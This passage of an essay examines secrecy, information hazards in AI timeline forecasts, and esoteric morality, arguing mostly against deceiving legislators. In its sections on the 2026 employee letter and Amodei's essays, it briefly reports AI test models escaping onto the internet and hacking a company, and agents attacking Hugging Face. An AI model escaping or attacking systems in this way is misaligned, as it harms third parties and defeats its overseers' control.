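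Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window and build up credibility. She declined, saying that many other groups were already taking this pragmatic approach, which left room for a blunter one, and that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. She also thought policymakers wouldn't pass strong enough laws unless they understood that MIRI expected AI to kill everyone, including their children. MIRI accepted that some people might dismiss it or stop inviting it.

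The first reason, that bluntness is valuable partly because other groups are being diplomatic, doesn't imply that those groups should all become blunt too. A legislator might be more willing to compromise with a moderate after meeting someone who wants a complete shutdown. But this is only honest if the moderates believe what they say, and MIRI claimed that many of them didn't.

In a review of 2024, the MIRI team said that some of its work needed discretion and that it was not yet discussing at least one large project. Even so, legislators could learn exactly what MIRI wanted from them.

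Conjecture is a less clear example. Leahy called openly for a halt while his company kept its technical secrets. But commenters on his and Alfour's post asked about Control AI, an anonymous campaign against responsible scaling policies. It had sent a truck around London's Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano estimating the danger. Eric Neyman, who worked at ARC, argued that people trying to change policy should say who they are. Control AI's website then named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as the campaign's director. Another reader defended anonymity as protection against unfair retaliation. The campaign had been open about its aims, but a legislator who saw the truck would also have wanted to know who was behind it.

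### Soares on speaking plainly

Nate Soares, who had announced MIRI's secrecy policy seven years earlier, urged people in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) to say what they actually believe about the risks, especially if they work in policy. By courage he means naming the main problem in plain language. A speaker can do this politely, and can tell a senator who disagrees that they might still work together where their interests overlap. Someone who works at an AI company can do it too, by saying that all such companies should ideally shut down but that she hopes to build the technology more carefully than others would.

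He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. They toned down their fears, and the boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official, who already shared the fears they were holding back, replied that he had much bigger worries, including AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

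One dinner doesn't prove much, and Soares's other political evidence is ambiguous. He had told friends drafting SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety reports from AI companies, to be more explicit about extinction. They weren't, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. One drafter concluded that an even milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had seen the bill as ordinary regulation of a new industry, because people who expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. He admits that he and the drafter each took the veto as support for what they already thought.

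His newer evidence came from advance readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said he had no time. Almost everyone they reached through loose personal connections also reacted well. But few celebrities replied to their cold emails, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some officials praised the book privately but wouldn't endorse it. The praise shows that blunt warnings can impress serious people, though the officials' reluctance suggests that agreeing in public was still politically risky.

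A reader who posts as Buck thought a blunter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He also argued that politicians had become more receptive mainly because AI had become more capable, not because campaigners had become braver. Soares recalled thinking at the time that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, being candid may well mean losing a particular vote, and people who defend candour have to argue that it's worth the loss.

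Another reader explained why he doesn't simply tell people that AI development should stop. He thinks the risk is closer to 25% than 90%, and he can imagine many ways a movement to stop AI would make things worse. He gave the example of leftists in Iran, who were confident that the Shah's rule had to end and then saw what replaced it. For him, speaking plainly includes stating these doubts, and campaigners who press people like him to drop them are asking them to exaggerate.

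### A changed plan and a false promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy, dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post had foreseen this in 2023, writing that a company could always argue that pausing alone does no good.

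Someone who says she will pause is lying only if she doesn't intend to at the time, and her later behaviour is only indirect evidence of what she intended. If Anthropic's leaders meant to pause and changed their minds as competition grew, they went back on a commitment. If they had always planned to pause only when they were ahead, they misled people by leaving out the condition. People who took a job there or opposed regulation because of the pledge lose out in both cases, but only the second means that the company was deceiving them when they made the decision. Finding out which happened would require knowing what the leaders told each other at the time. A commenter foresaw the problem, so the leaders could have foreseen it too, but this doesn't show that they did.

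### The letter of July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of leading AI companies warned that automated AI research might soon outrun people's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress. One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, and others signed later. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

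The AI lab employees who signed the open letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, though many readers could have thought so. CNN ran Hadas Gold's (2026) report under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, admired the wording. He noted that the drafters asked for preparation instead of action, said "pacing" instead of "pause", and didn't spell out the full scale of the threat, so that people with different views could sign.

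Leahy and Alfour dislike this kind of tactical drafting, but it needn't mislead anyone. A joint statement normally contains only what its signatories agree on, and these signatories could explain their own views on the same website. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. A legislator therefore can't assume that all 1,171 signatories support a slowdown. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. The silent experts in the earlier example lacked this kind of common knowledge.

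Some signatories may have recently changed their minds rather than hidden their views. Only the week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company, which may have persuaded them. Another signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that progress in AI had surprised her every few months for years, however often she revised her predictions. Others may have held the same view for a long time and waited to say so until others would join them. We can't tell from the signatures who belongs to which group. We also can't tell what share of employees agree, since nobody knows how many refused to sign or never saw the letter.

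### Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He argued that models were then so limited that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

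Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, described the essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown as "a real reversal". He had reversed his position on policy, but his estimates of AI's dangers and timeline had been public for months. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a January essay in which he complained about exaggerated talk of doom but also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reported that he thought world-transforming AI might be two years away.

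Three explanations fit the September essay. Amodei may have changed his mind, as he says. He may have wanted a slowdown earlier and kept quiet until it was safe to ask for one. Or he may be exaggerating now, because a company whose products sound dangerously powerful can attract investors. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, while others thought it asked for far too little. The events Amodei cites support the first explanation, since they happened in 2026 and could not have influenced him before, although someone who had been waiting for an excuse would cite them too.

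*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) doesn't confirm Leahy and Alfour's claim that many company leaders privately wanted to stop. In it, Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risks acceptable, because he couldn't otherwise justify Anthropic's strategy. That is a reason to give the belief less weight, but Amodei may still hold it sincerely, as people often do with beliefs that suit them.

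Amodei added in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI couldn't be built safely. He proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, who could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They would find it much harder to check whether he intended to keep this commitment when he wrote it.

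## When a forecast or an intention is itself hazardous

The researcher can safely admit that she wants a halt, because nobody can build anything with her opinion, but publishing her shortcut would be dangerous. Other statements are harder to classify. A company that admits it plans to use a certain training method reveals an intention but also shows its rivals which method to try. A laboratory that brings forward its forecast of human-level AI reveals a belief, and perhaps also that it has found something.

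### What a company is interested in

Conjecture's secrecy policy gives five examples of information that staff should presume hazardous. The first three are code, techniques and theories that outsiders don't have. The last two are that the company uses, or is interested in using, a published technique for training networks faster. Neither fact reveals anything new about how the technique works, but Conjecture considers both dangerous because they "attract more attention" to ideas that do harm on average. Bostrom calls this kind of danger an attention hazard.

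Suppose there are 1,000 published ideas for faster training, only one of them works well on large models, and a rival can test only 20. If he picks at random, he has a 2% chance of finding the good one. If he learns which one Conjecture uses, he will test it first. If he learns only that its staff are interested in 40 of the ideas, and the good one is among them, his chance is 50%. Knowing the company's intentions therefore helps him a great deal, and he can learn them before the company has tested anything.

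The hazard of revealing interest in a technique depends on who is interested. Rivals would pay close attention to a leading laboratory's choice of technique and much less to a small start-up's, and they would learn nothing from either choice if everyone already used the technique.

Warning people can draw attention too. In one of the policy's scenarios, an employee at a conference hears someone talking publicly about an idea very similar to a secret project. If he warns the speaker, he may reveal that the idea is valuable. Conjecture advises him to talk to the speaker only if he is confident he won't let anything slip, and otherwise to tell his project lead and the coordinator.

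But a funder who supports Conjecture because it works on safety has good reason to ask whether it is also trying to speed up AI. An employee could answer, "We are trying to make training faster, but I can't say how." That would tell a rival very little, since most AI companies want faster training, whereas naming the technique would be dangerous. The policy's wording doesn't clearly separate the aim from the technique, but its argument about attention only supports withholding the technique's name.

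Forecasts are not among the five examples. The policy says that Conjecture should explicitly extend the scope if it wants to hide other types of information, so staff can't quietly treat the company's timelines as hazardous.

### Jessica Taylor's unpublished forecast

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that people she doesn't name discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would be developed. They said that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists, the community around the LessWrong forum, would make AI come sooner and so make it more dangerous. She says the post would have resembled forecasting work she published later, and invites readers to judge how dangerous that work was.

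By her account, MIRI's leaders had come to expect AGI soon, and she disagreed. This suggests her estimate was later than theirs, in which case publishing it would hardly have encouraged anyone to hurry. The danger would have come from the discussion, where people who expected AGI sooner might have explained why. Discouraging such posts also affects dissenters more than leaders, because a dissenter's opinion, unlike a leader's, usually can't spread through an office without a blog post.

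Taylor adds that the secrecy made it hard to talk about the silencing itself, and that people aren't free to speak if they can't discuss the limits on their speech. To argue that her post was harmless, she would have had to describe its contents and the objections to it, which could have started the conversation the objectors wanted to avoid. She also writes that executives discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR. If nobody may describe the restrictions, outsiders can't tell whether a post was held back to protect the world or an institution's reputation. After she left, MIRI at least published a rule that others could criticise, in its *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), although that rule was about research results.

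This is one person's recollection from about four years later. Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood on some specific claims. His examples were not about the forecast, and he neither confirmed nor disputed what she wrote about it.

Other readers did discuss it. One asked whether anybody would defend the reason she had been given. He thought public discussion of timelines in that community was very unlikely to affect when AI arrived, and could help alignment researchers think about something important. Another partly defended the reason. He believed that talk of short timelines had encouraged research into scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data, and that this research had helped persuade OpenAI to build much larger models. He still guessed that open discussion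 had done more good than harm. His account is plausible, but he offered it as an impression, and it's hard to know what OpenAI would have done otherwise.

A third reader thought that saying "timelines are short" was harmless, but that adding "because the path to AGI is such-and-such" might not be.

### Which part of a forecast is dangerous?

That reader's distinction can be taken one step further, since the reason for a forecast may be a general direction or a detailed result.

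| Part of the forecast | What the researcher might say | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The number | "I expect human-level AI by 2030." | Hurry, if he believes her |
| The reasons | "Most companies are neglecting a line of research that is starting to work." | Look for that line of research and move people onto it |
| The technical evidence | "Here is my shortcut, and here is how much time it saved." | Copy it |

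The technical evidence is the most dangerous part of a forecast, for the same reasons as any other dangerous result, and the date itself is usually the least dangerous. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were publishing early dates, so one more from an independent researcher would hardly start a race. A forecaster who had published short timelines said he hadn't noticed any rise in Nvidia's share price, though he admitted that this was hard to judge. He added that venture capitalists who came to expect rapid growth mostly wanted to invest in small companies building on existing models, because few could afford to invest in the large laboratories. The reader who thought it harmless to state short timelines made an exception for a famous scientist or politician who announces in a major newspaper that a focused project could build AGI today, because that might contribute to a worldwide sprint.

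The reasons behind a forecast are the difficult part. Pointing to a trend everyone can see adds little, but naming an obscure line of research, or giving new evidence for an unpopular one, could do harm. The risk also depends on who could act on those reasons. Only a few companies can take the missing step if it requires ten times as much computing power, but if a university group could take it for a few thousand dollars, even a vague hint might be dangerous.

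Another reader had thought in about 2014 that image software might work on music, since a song can be represented as a picture of its frequencies. The first similar paper he knew of appeared in 2018. He couldn't tell whether anyone would have acted on a post about his idea, or whether the post would have made such a paper appear sooner. A sceptic replied to this kind of worry that a forecaster's reasons are dangerous only if she knows the path to AGI very precisely, and that if the path is so short, others will soon stumble on it anyway. That weakens the case for permanent secrecy, but a delay of a year or two could still be worthwhile.

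Withholding the reasons for a forecast also makes it hard to trust. One forum post describes an AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. The organisation said it was keeping many of its reasons secret because they would help people build AGI sooner. These claims could all be true, but outsiders can't test them, and an organisation with no good reasons could say the same thing.

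Several people may also rely on the same secret without the listener knowing. Suppose the legislator puts the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Four experts tell him it is more likely than he thinks, but won't say why. If each has separate evidence that doubles the odds, he should move to 16 to 9, or 64%. If all four are trusting one colleague's unpublished result, he should double the odds only once and move to 18%. They could help him a lot by saying whether they have seen the evidence themselves and whether it came from the same person. Their answers might reveal that a secret result exists, but not what it is.

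### How a changed date can reveal a breakthrough

A change in a published forecast can reveal technical information. Suppose a laboratory publishes, every quarter, the date by which it thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI. One quarter the date jumps from 2034 to 2031. Jumps this large follow 80% of the laboratory's breakthroughs, which occur in 5% of quarters. They also follow 10% of the other quarters, when staff revise a model or a competitor releases a surprising product.

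In 1,000 quarters, 50 would have breakthroughs, and the date would jump after 40 of those and after 95 of the other 950. So 40 of the 135 jumps, or about 30%, would follow a breakthrough. A rival who sees the date jump learns nothing about what the laboratory found, but the probability that it found something rises from 5% to about 30%, which may be enough to make him work harder or try to steal the discovery. Flyorov drew a similar conclusion about the American bomb from the absence of fission papers. If the date stays the same, the probability falls to about 1%.

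A change in someone's AGI forecast reveals more than the date itself, because forecasters disagree so widely. In 2017, eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated when AGI would arrive, and their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, according to the person who ran the exercise. Someone who sees a forecast of 2031 for the first time can't tell whether the forecaster has secret information or just tends by temperament to predict earlier dates than most. If the same forecaster said 2034 three months ago, temperament is a less likely explanation.

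Explaining the harmless jumps makes the others more revealing. Suppose the laboratory gives its reasons whenever they are safe to share.

| What an observer sees | Chance of a breakthrough that quarter |
|---|---|
| The date doesn't jump | 1% |
| The date jumps, and the laboratory never explains jumps | 30% |
| It jumps without explanation, and the laboratory explains half of its ordinary jumps | 46% |
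| It jumps without explanation, and the laboratory explains all of its ordinary jumps | 100% |

The more openly a laboratory explains jumps in its timeline forecasts, the more clearly an unexplained jump points to a secret breakthrough. The laboratory can avoid this by never explaining individual jumps and by discussing the public evidence about timelines in a separate report.

### Fixed dates, ranges and unexplained numbers

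Fixed publication dates prevent the timing of a forecast from revealing anything. If the laboratory published whenever it changed its mind, a new forecast a week after a large experiment would be easy to interpret. Publishing less often also helps. Suppose the laboratory publishes once a year, and the forecast date jumps if any of the four quarters justified a change. After a jump, the chance that a breakthrough occurred in any particular quarter is about 10%, compared with 30% under quarterly publication. The jump still raises the chance that one occurred at some point in the year from 19% to 36%. But the legislator may then be working from a forecast that is almost a year old.

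Ranges help less than they seem to. If the laboratory names only a five-year span, such as 2030 to 2034, a change from 2034 to 2031 stays hidden, but a change from 2036 to 2033 shows. If the old date was equally likely to be any year in its span, 40% of three-year changes stay hidden. But the range hides harmless changes just as often as those caused by breakthroughs, so when a change does show, the chance of a breakthrough is still 30%. Wider spans would hide more changes but give the legislator less information. The laboratory must also be honest about the range. It can say "we think the early 2030s" when it has a more exact date in mind, but it would be lying if it said it couldn't narrow the date down further.

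Publishing a number without its technical basis keeps the method secret but still reveals that the forecast has jumped. It is the most useful of these remedies for a researcher whose forecast nobody tracks from quarter to quarter. She can tell the legislator, "I expect human-level AI by 2030, and part of my reason is a result I won't publish. Without it I would say 2033." He can then decide how much to trust the unpublished part. A laboratory with rivals watching might not want to reveal that it has such a result.

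The laboratory could also hide its breakthroughs by moving its published date at random. This would work, but the legislator would then read dates that the laboratory didn't believe.

### When silence is justified and a false date isn't

The researcher has a good reason to withhold her forecast date if someone could do harm with the date alone and couldn't learn as much from other published forecasts. This will seldom be true of an independent forecaster. It is more likely for a laboratory whose forecast depends on its own secret results. Even then, a vaguer answer may be safe. If the legislator only needs to know whether human-level AI is likely before a law takes effect in 2035, the laboratory can tell him that and keep the exact year private. The researcher's wish for a halt doesn't meet this standard. She may lose influence by revealing it, but that is a tactical reason for silence and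 doesn't make the knowledge dangerous.

Silence has costs too. Governments can hardly weigh MIRI's call for a worldwide shutdown without some idea of how long they have.

People also reveal their beliefs through their actions. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* says he knows of no official timeline prediction by Yudkowsky. But in 2017, Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. The bet doesn't reveal his exact estimate, but anyone who heard of it could tell that he didn't expect AI to take a century. A forecaster who wanted to hide her timeline completely would also have to avoid revealing it through her bets, grants and hiring.

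Publishing a false date, unlike withholding one, deceives everyone who relies on the forecast to prepare. Suppose a laboratory's real estimate is 2031, but it publishes 2034 to keep a rival from learning about its breakthrough. A legislator who trusts that date drafts a law that takes effect in 2032 and thinks he has two years to spare, when by the laboratory's own estimate the law will come a year late. If the laboratory had refused to publish a date, he would have known to look elsewhere.

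The best objection is that refusing to give a date may not protect the secret. If the laboratory has published a date every quarter for years and suddenly stops, people will guess why. An honest jump in the forecast would suggest a 30% chance of a breakthrough, an unexplained silence might suggest a chance near 100%, and repeating last quarter's date would suggest about 1%. With a reckless rival watching, the false date is the only answer that keeps the secret, and a badly timed law may do much less harm than a race.

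A laboratory can largely prevent this by announcing in advance that it will sometimes skip a forecast. It could then skip the forecast after every breakthrough and after a random quarter of the periods without one. A missing forecast would then mean a 17% chance of a breakthrough, which reveals less than a jump in an honest forecast would. The legislator would lose more than a quarter of the forecasts, but he could believe the rest.

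That doesn't help a laboratory that made no such arrangement and has just found something terrible. It might then face a choice like that of someone hiding a fugitive, and it's hard to insist that no danger could justify a false date. But the laboratory would have to keep publishing false dates for as long as the breakthrough stayed secret, while governments planned around them. It would also be deciding whether its own deception was justified, when the secret it considers too dangerous to reveal is probably worth a great deal of money to it.

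## How reasoning about dangerous knowledge can come to justify deceiving the public

A laboratory that publishes a forecast with a false date to hide a breakthrough also has to hide its willingness to do so, because otherwise nobody would rely on its forecasts. To defend this deception, it would need what philosophers call esoteric morality, the view that some acts are right only if they, or the principle behind them, are kept secret from the public. The idea goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates proposes getting citizens to accept their rank in the city by telling them a "noble lie" that a god mixed gold, silver, iron or bronze into their souls.

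Someone can think researchers should withhold dangerous methods without believing any of this. But she can start from that view and come to believe it without noticing a large change of mind.

### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

The classic argument for esoteric morality is in Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick was a utilitarian, who thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In book IV, chapter 5, he asks when a utilitarian may break a rule that nearly everyone accepts, such as the rule against lying.

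Some exceptions to the rule against lying don't need to be kept secret. Suppose someone asks a voter how he voted in a secret ballot, and he answers falsely. Lies usually do harm by misleading the person who hears them and by making people trust each other less. But misleading this questioner is useful, and if people stop believing what others say about their votes, the ballot becomes more secret, as intended. So the voter could gladly recommend the same lie to everybody.

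Other exceptions are harmless only if few people make them. If everyone chose celibacy the human race would end, yet common sense allows one person to choose it, because plenty of others will want to marry. Sidgwick thinks the same reasoning can't excuse an occasional lie, even though most people are honest. People go on wanting to marry even if they consider celibacy acceptable, but they are honest partly because they believe lying is wrong. If everyone agreed that people may lie if they like, that belief would fade, and so would the honesty that depends on it. A person who excuses his own lies this way is therefore relying on others to keep believing that lying is wrong.

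Sidgwick thought utilitarians would more often want exceptions for people of unusual intellect, temperament or character. A complicated rule might do good if such people follow it but harm if everyone else does, so a utilitarian has to consider how far his example and advice will spread. Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do, and to recommend privately, what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He thought it may even be right to do in perfect secrecy what one shouldn't recommend to a friend.

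Sidgwick knew that most people believe secrecy never makes a bad act right. He considered that belief false but useful, because social disapproval can restrain only the wrongdoing that others find out about, and people who hide what they do tend to become less truthful. He therefore wrote, in a published book, that the doctrine "that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". He added that if utilitarians couldn't keep it secret, it might be best for ordinary people to reject it.

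Sidgwick expected justified cases of this kind to be rare. He noticed that professions or sections of society that relax a moral rule for themselves have usually done so for their members' convenience, not for the good of the community. AI researchers who think their work exempts them from ordinary honesty are a group of this kind.

### De Lazari-Radek and Singer's defence

In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick by arguing from consequentialism, the wider family of views that judge acts by their results. If an act's results decide whether it is right, and publicity changes those results, then publicity can change whether the act is right. Suppose an examiner could save a student's career by adding one mark to his paper, without harming anyone, and was certain that no one would ever know. If people did find out, they would stop trusting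 all her marks. A consequentialist who says she shouldn't add the mark, even in secret, has to explain why she should choose the worse outcome.

Their second argument is about why this conclusion feels wrong. Society works better if people firmly disapprove of secret exceptions. We should therefore expect decent people to disapprove even of an exception that did only good, so their discomfort is weak evidence against the theory that allows it. This reply is clever, but if a theory can explain away every feeling that it is mistaken, its supporters can no longer use those feelings to notice when it really is.

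A moral theory can recommend its own concealment without contradicting itself, because whether it is true and whether people should hear about it are separate questions. Stafforini, in *esoteric morality*, quotes Jonathan Glover, who argued in 1975 that a morality isn't incoherent just because spreading it would do harm by its own standards. Stafforini also quotes William Lycan's 1987 joke that he firmly believed in a form of utilitarianism but the principle of utility forbade him to say so.

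De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons to support openness in ethics and avoid esoteric morality in most circumstances, as their critic Brad Hooker (2010) reports in *Publicity in morality*.

### Williams, Rawls and Hooker

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. He was describing an elite that runs other people's lives by a theory it won't explain to them. Even if the elite does know better, the people it governs have no way of finding out, and an elite that knew no better would behave the same way.

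In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made publicity a condition on any acceptable principles of justice. He treats such principles as terms that free and equal people could agree to live by. Everyone must be able to know what the terms are and that others accept them, because people cannot agree to terms that are hidden from them.

Hooker holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. These rules have to be suitable for teaching, for guiding people's reactions to one another, and for justifying one's behaviour to others. A secret rule is useless for most of these purposes. He also points out that on the rival view, which judges every act by its results, including acts of blaming and punishing, someone could do the right thing while everyone else was right to punish him for it.

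Sidgwick had already accepted this implication. He thought it might be best for A to do something and for B, C and D to blame him for it. A secret morality can rank acts from better to worse, but people can't use it to justify themselves to each other. The two sides disagree about whether a morality also has to serve that purpose. Justification matters a great deal between an adviser and a legislator, because the legislator acts on the adviser's word and then has to answer to voters.

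Defending esoteric morality in public can also make people doubt the defender's other moral claims. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan says that Singer's principles demand enormous sacrifices, but that Singer came to promote giving roughly 10% of income to charity without explaining the change. Caplan suspects that Singer still believes in the higher standard and hides it because it puts people off. He thinks the 2010 paper strongly confirms this.

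Singer could be honest in asking for the lower target. Suppose asking for 50% of income persuades one person in 100, while asking for 10% persuades one in ten. If they all earn the same, the first request raises 0.5% of the audience's total income and the second raises 1%. Singer could explain this to his audience, and most of those who would have given would probably still do so. He would be lying only if he told them that 10% was all morality required and didn't believe it. But readers who know he has defended secret morality can't easily tell whether he is being honest.

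### What a hazard policy can announce

The arguments for secrecy about pathogens and for esoteric morality both start from the fact that true beliefs can do harm. They differ in whether the secrecy they support passes the publicity test, which requires that a person be able to announce a policy of concealment and defend it openly.

MIRI announced that it would withhold most of its research, and the research stayed secret. Conjecture published its rules for hiding projects. Rivals can infer from such announcements that there may be something worth looking for, but they don't get the research itself. By contrast, if the researcher announced, "I expect human-level AI by 2030, but I tell legislators 2060 because they would overreact," the deception would stop working as soon as the legislators heard about it.

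Some lies pass the test. Sidgwick's voter can defend his false answer in public, and police forces openly admit that they use undercover officers. People can accept a rule that lets others sometimes deceive them if they know the rule and its purpose. A laboratory might try to justify false forecasts this way, by announcing that it occasionally publishes them to protect its breakthroughs. But legislators would then stop relying on its forecasts, so it would do better to publish none.

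A consequentialist can object that the test begs the question, because it rules out some acts that would have the best results. The test does fail as a proof that esoteric morality is false. But it is useful in practice because it exposes a person's reasoning to people who have different interests and might find a mistake in it. Sidgwick's argument relies on enlightened people knowing that they are enlightened. The researcher may be wrong to think she is enlightened, and if she keeps her policy secret, nobody can tell her so.

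### Five steps from a secret method to a secret policy

The researcher has a good reason to withhold her training shortcut. She can come to justify deceiving the legislator by extending that reason a little at a time.

| What changes | How she might put it to herself | The premise she adds |
|---|---|---|
| The harm grows from misuse to unwelcome reactions. | "If people learn how fast AI is moving, they'll panic and pass bad laws." | A bad reaction is a hazard in the same way as misuse. |
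| The audience grows from bad actors to the public. | "I can't tell who will panic, so nobody should hear it." | The public as a whole would do more harm than good with the information. |
| The secret grows from methods to her own views. | "My forecast would alarm them as much as my results would." | Her opinions are as dangerous as her methods. |
| Silence becomes a cover story. | "If I refuse to answer, he'll guess. I'll say 2060." | A refusal would fail, and a falsehood would do less harm than the truth. |
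| The policy itself becomes secret. | "If he knew I did this, he wouldn't believe me." | The people she deceives have no right to know the rule or to object to it. |

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers any harm that true information may cause, so a researcher could use it to count people's reactions to her work as harms. But a legislator who reads her forecast and proposes a strict law is doing his job, whereas someone who steals her method to build a dangerous system is doing something that she and the legislator both want to prevent. To treat the legislator's response as a hazard, she would need evidence that he is likely to respond badly and would regret it once he knew more. People who might stampede out of a crowded theatre meet that standard, but a legislator doesn't meet it just because she considers his law too strict.

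Keeping a dangerous method from everyone often makes sense, because one malicious reader can do all the damage. Suppose one reader in a million is malicious and each such reader has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If ten million people read the paper, the chance of a disaster is almost 10%. A forecast is different, because a few frightened readers can't pass a law on their own. Someone who wants to hide a forecast would have to show that the public at large, or the officials who act for it, would respond badly, and that calmer people wouldn't restrain them.

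Extending secrecy from methods to opinions needs a stronger defence than it usually gets. It is justified when an opinion reveals something technical, as a laboratory's revised forecast can. People told Jessica Taylor not to publish her opinions because discussion would make AI arrive sooner, but that claim is much harder to establish.

A researcher who believes the truth would do harm still has to show two things to justify a cover story like the CIA's tale about mining the seabed. Refusing to answer must give the secret away, and the lie must do less harm than the truth, counting the harm to everyone who relies on it, including people she never meant to deceive. This is easiest to show when the lie is narrow and brief. Szilard's misleading reply to Louis Turner in 1940 concerned only who wanted one paper withheld, but nobody knows whether the truth would have persuaded Turner just as well.

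The researcher can hide a lie without hiding the rule that permits it. An undercover officer has to conceal her identity, but her police force doesn't have to conceal that it employs such officers. The researcher needs to hide her rule only if the people she deceives would refuse to accept it. She might argue that they would thank her once they learned what disaster she had prevented. But she could ask a few of them now, in confidence, whether they accept the rule, such as the members of a legislative committee that already handles secrets. If she is afraid to ask even them, she probably doubts that they would agree.

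Someone can find all five premises plausible and still be wrong to accept their conclusion. If she is 80% confident of each one, assuming the earlier ones are true, she should be only about 33% confident that they all hold. At 90% each, the figure is about 59%, which is a weak basis for deceiving a government.

### Why it is hard to stop partway

Slippery slope arguments often fail because people can stop at any step. For example, MIRI stated its opinions bluntly while keeping its research private, and Conjecture wrote its policy so that embarrassment would not count as a hazard. A careful definition of "hazard" would be enough to prevent the slide if the steps were connected only by the fact that the word can describe them all, but other pressures also lead people from one step to the next.

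The person who judges the hazard may gain from the secrecy. The researcher gives up a publication when she withholds her shortcut, so she has some reason to ask whether it is really dangerous. But withholding her forecast and her aims lets her avoid criticism and may help her raise money. She therefore needs better evidence for the later steps than for the earlier ones, but has more reason to accept worse evidence when she reaches them.

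She also hides the evidence for her judgement. A colleague can't tell her that a result is harmless if he hasn't seen it. She is also unlikely to learn from events that she was wrong, because no disaster follows whether the result she withholds is dangerous or harmless, and in both cases she can conclude that her caution worked. She would get clearer feedback from publishing something by mistake.

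Each extension also weakens the protection against the next one. Once she keeps her aims secret, the legislator can't ask whether they influence what she calls hazardous. When she uses a cover story, he no longer realises he is missing anything. If she keeps her policy secret as well, he can't argue against it.

### A complaint from biosecurity

People who try to prevent catastrophic pandemics have more reason than most for secrecy, since a careless description of a threat could help someone carry it out. One member of the effective altruism movement's biosecurity community has publicly complained about the effects of this secrecy on the field. Even senior professionals disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and they often can't explain to a junior colleague why an idea is too dangerous without repeating it. According to the complaint, staff at Open Philanthropy, who controlled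 the community's recruitment and training, were more cautious than many experts and had too little time to explain themselves, so junior people deferred to judgements they couldn't examine.

A researcher who commented on the complaint thought that newcomers had come to accept a short list of approved projects without question. People kept asking the researcher whether working in biosecurity meant working on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, which can disinfect air. Other promising defences got little attention, and even some experienced people seemed reluctant to explore them.

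The secrecy also affected advice to governments. The complaint gives the example of stockpiling powered respirators. At $500 each, buying them for 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion. They last only about five years, so the stockpile would cost $8 billion a year before storage. To justify the expense, an advocate would have to explain what kind of pathogen could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe and why ordinary masks wouldn't be enough, but she is least willing to discuss those details. One mentor said that advocates couldn't fully disclose their reasons and that this was making outsiders suspicious. A professor who sympathised with the movement couldn't see how its members expected to solve a problem whose nature they couldn't discuss.

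This supports the claim that hazard judgements can go unreviewed, though much of the evidence is anonymous and comes from one community. It doesn't show that anyone lied. The advocates had only withheld threat details from the public, and they may have been right to. But a legislator who hears "I can't tell you why, but you should spend $8 billion a year" can't tell a well-founded warning from a mistaken one.

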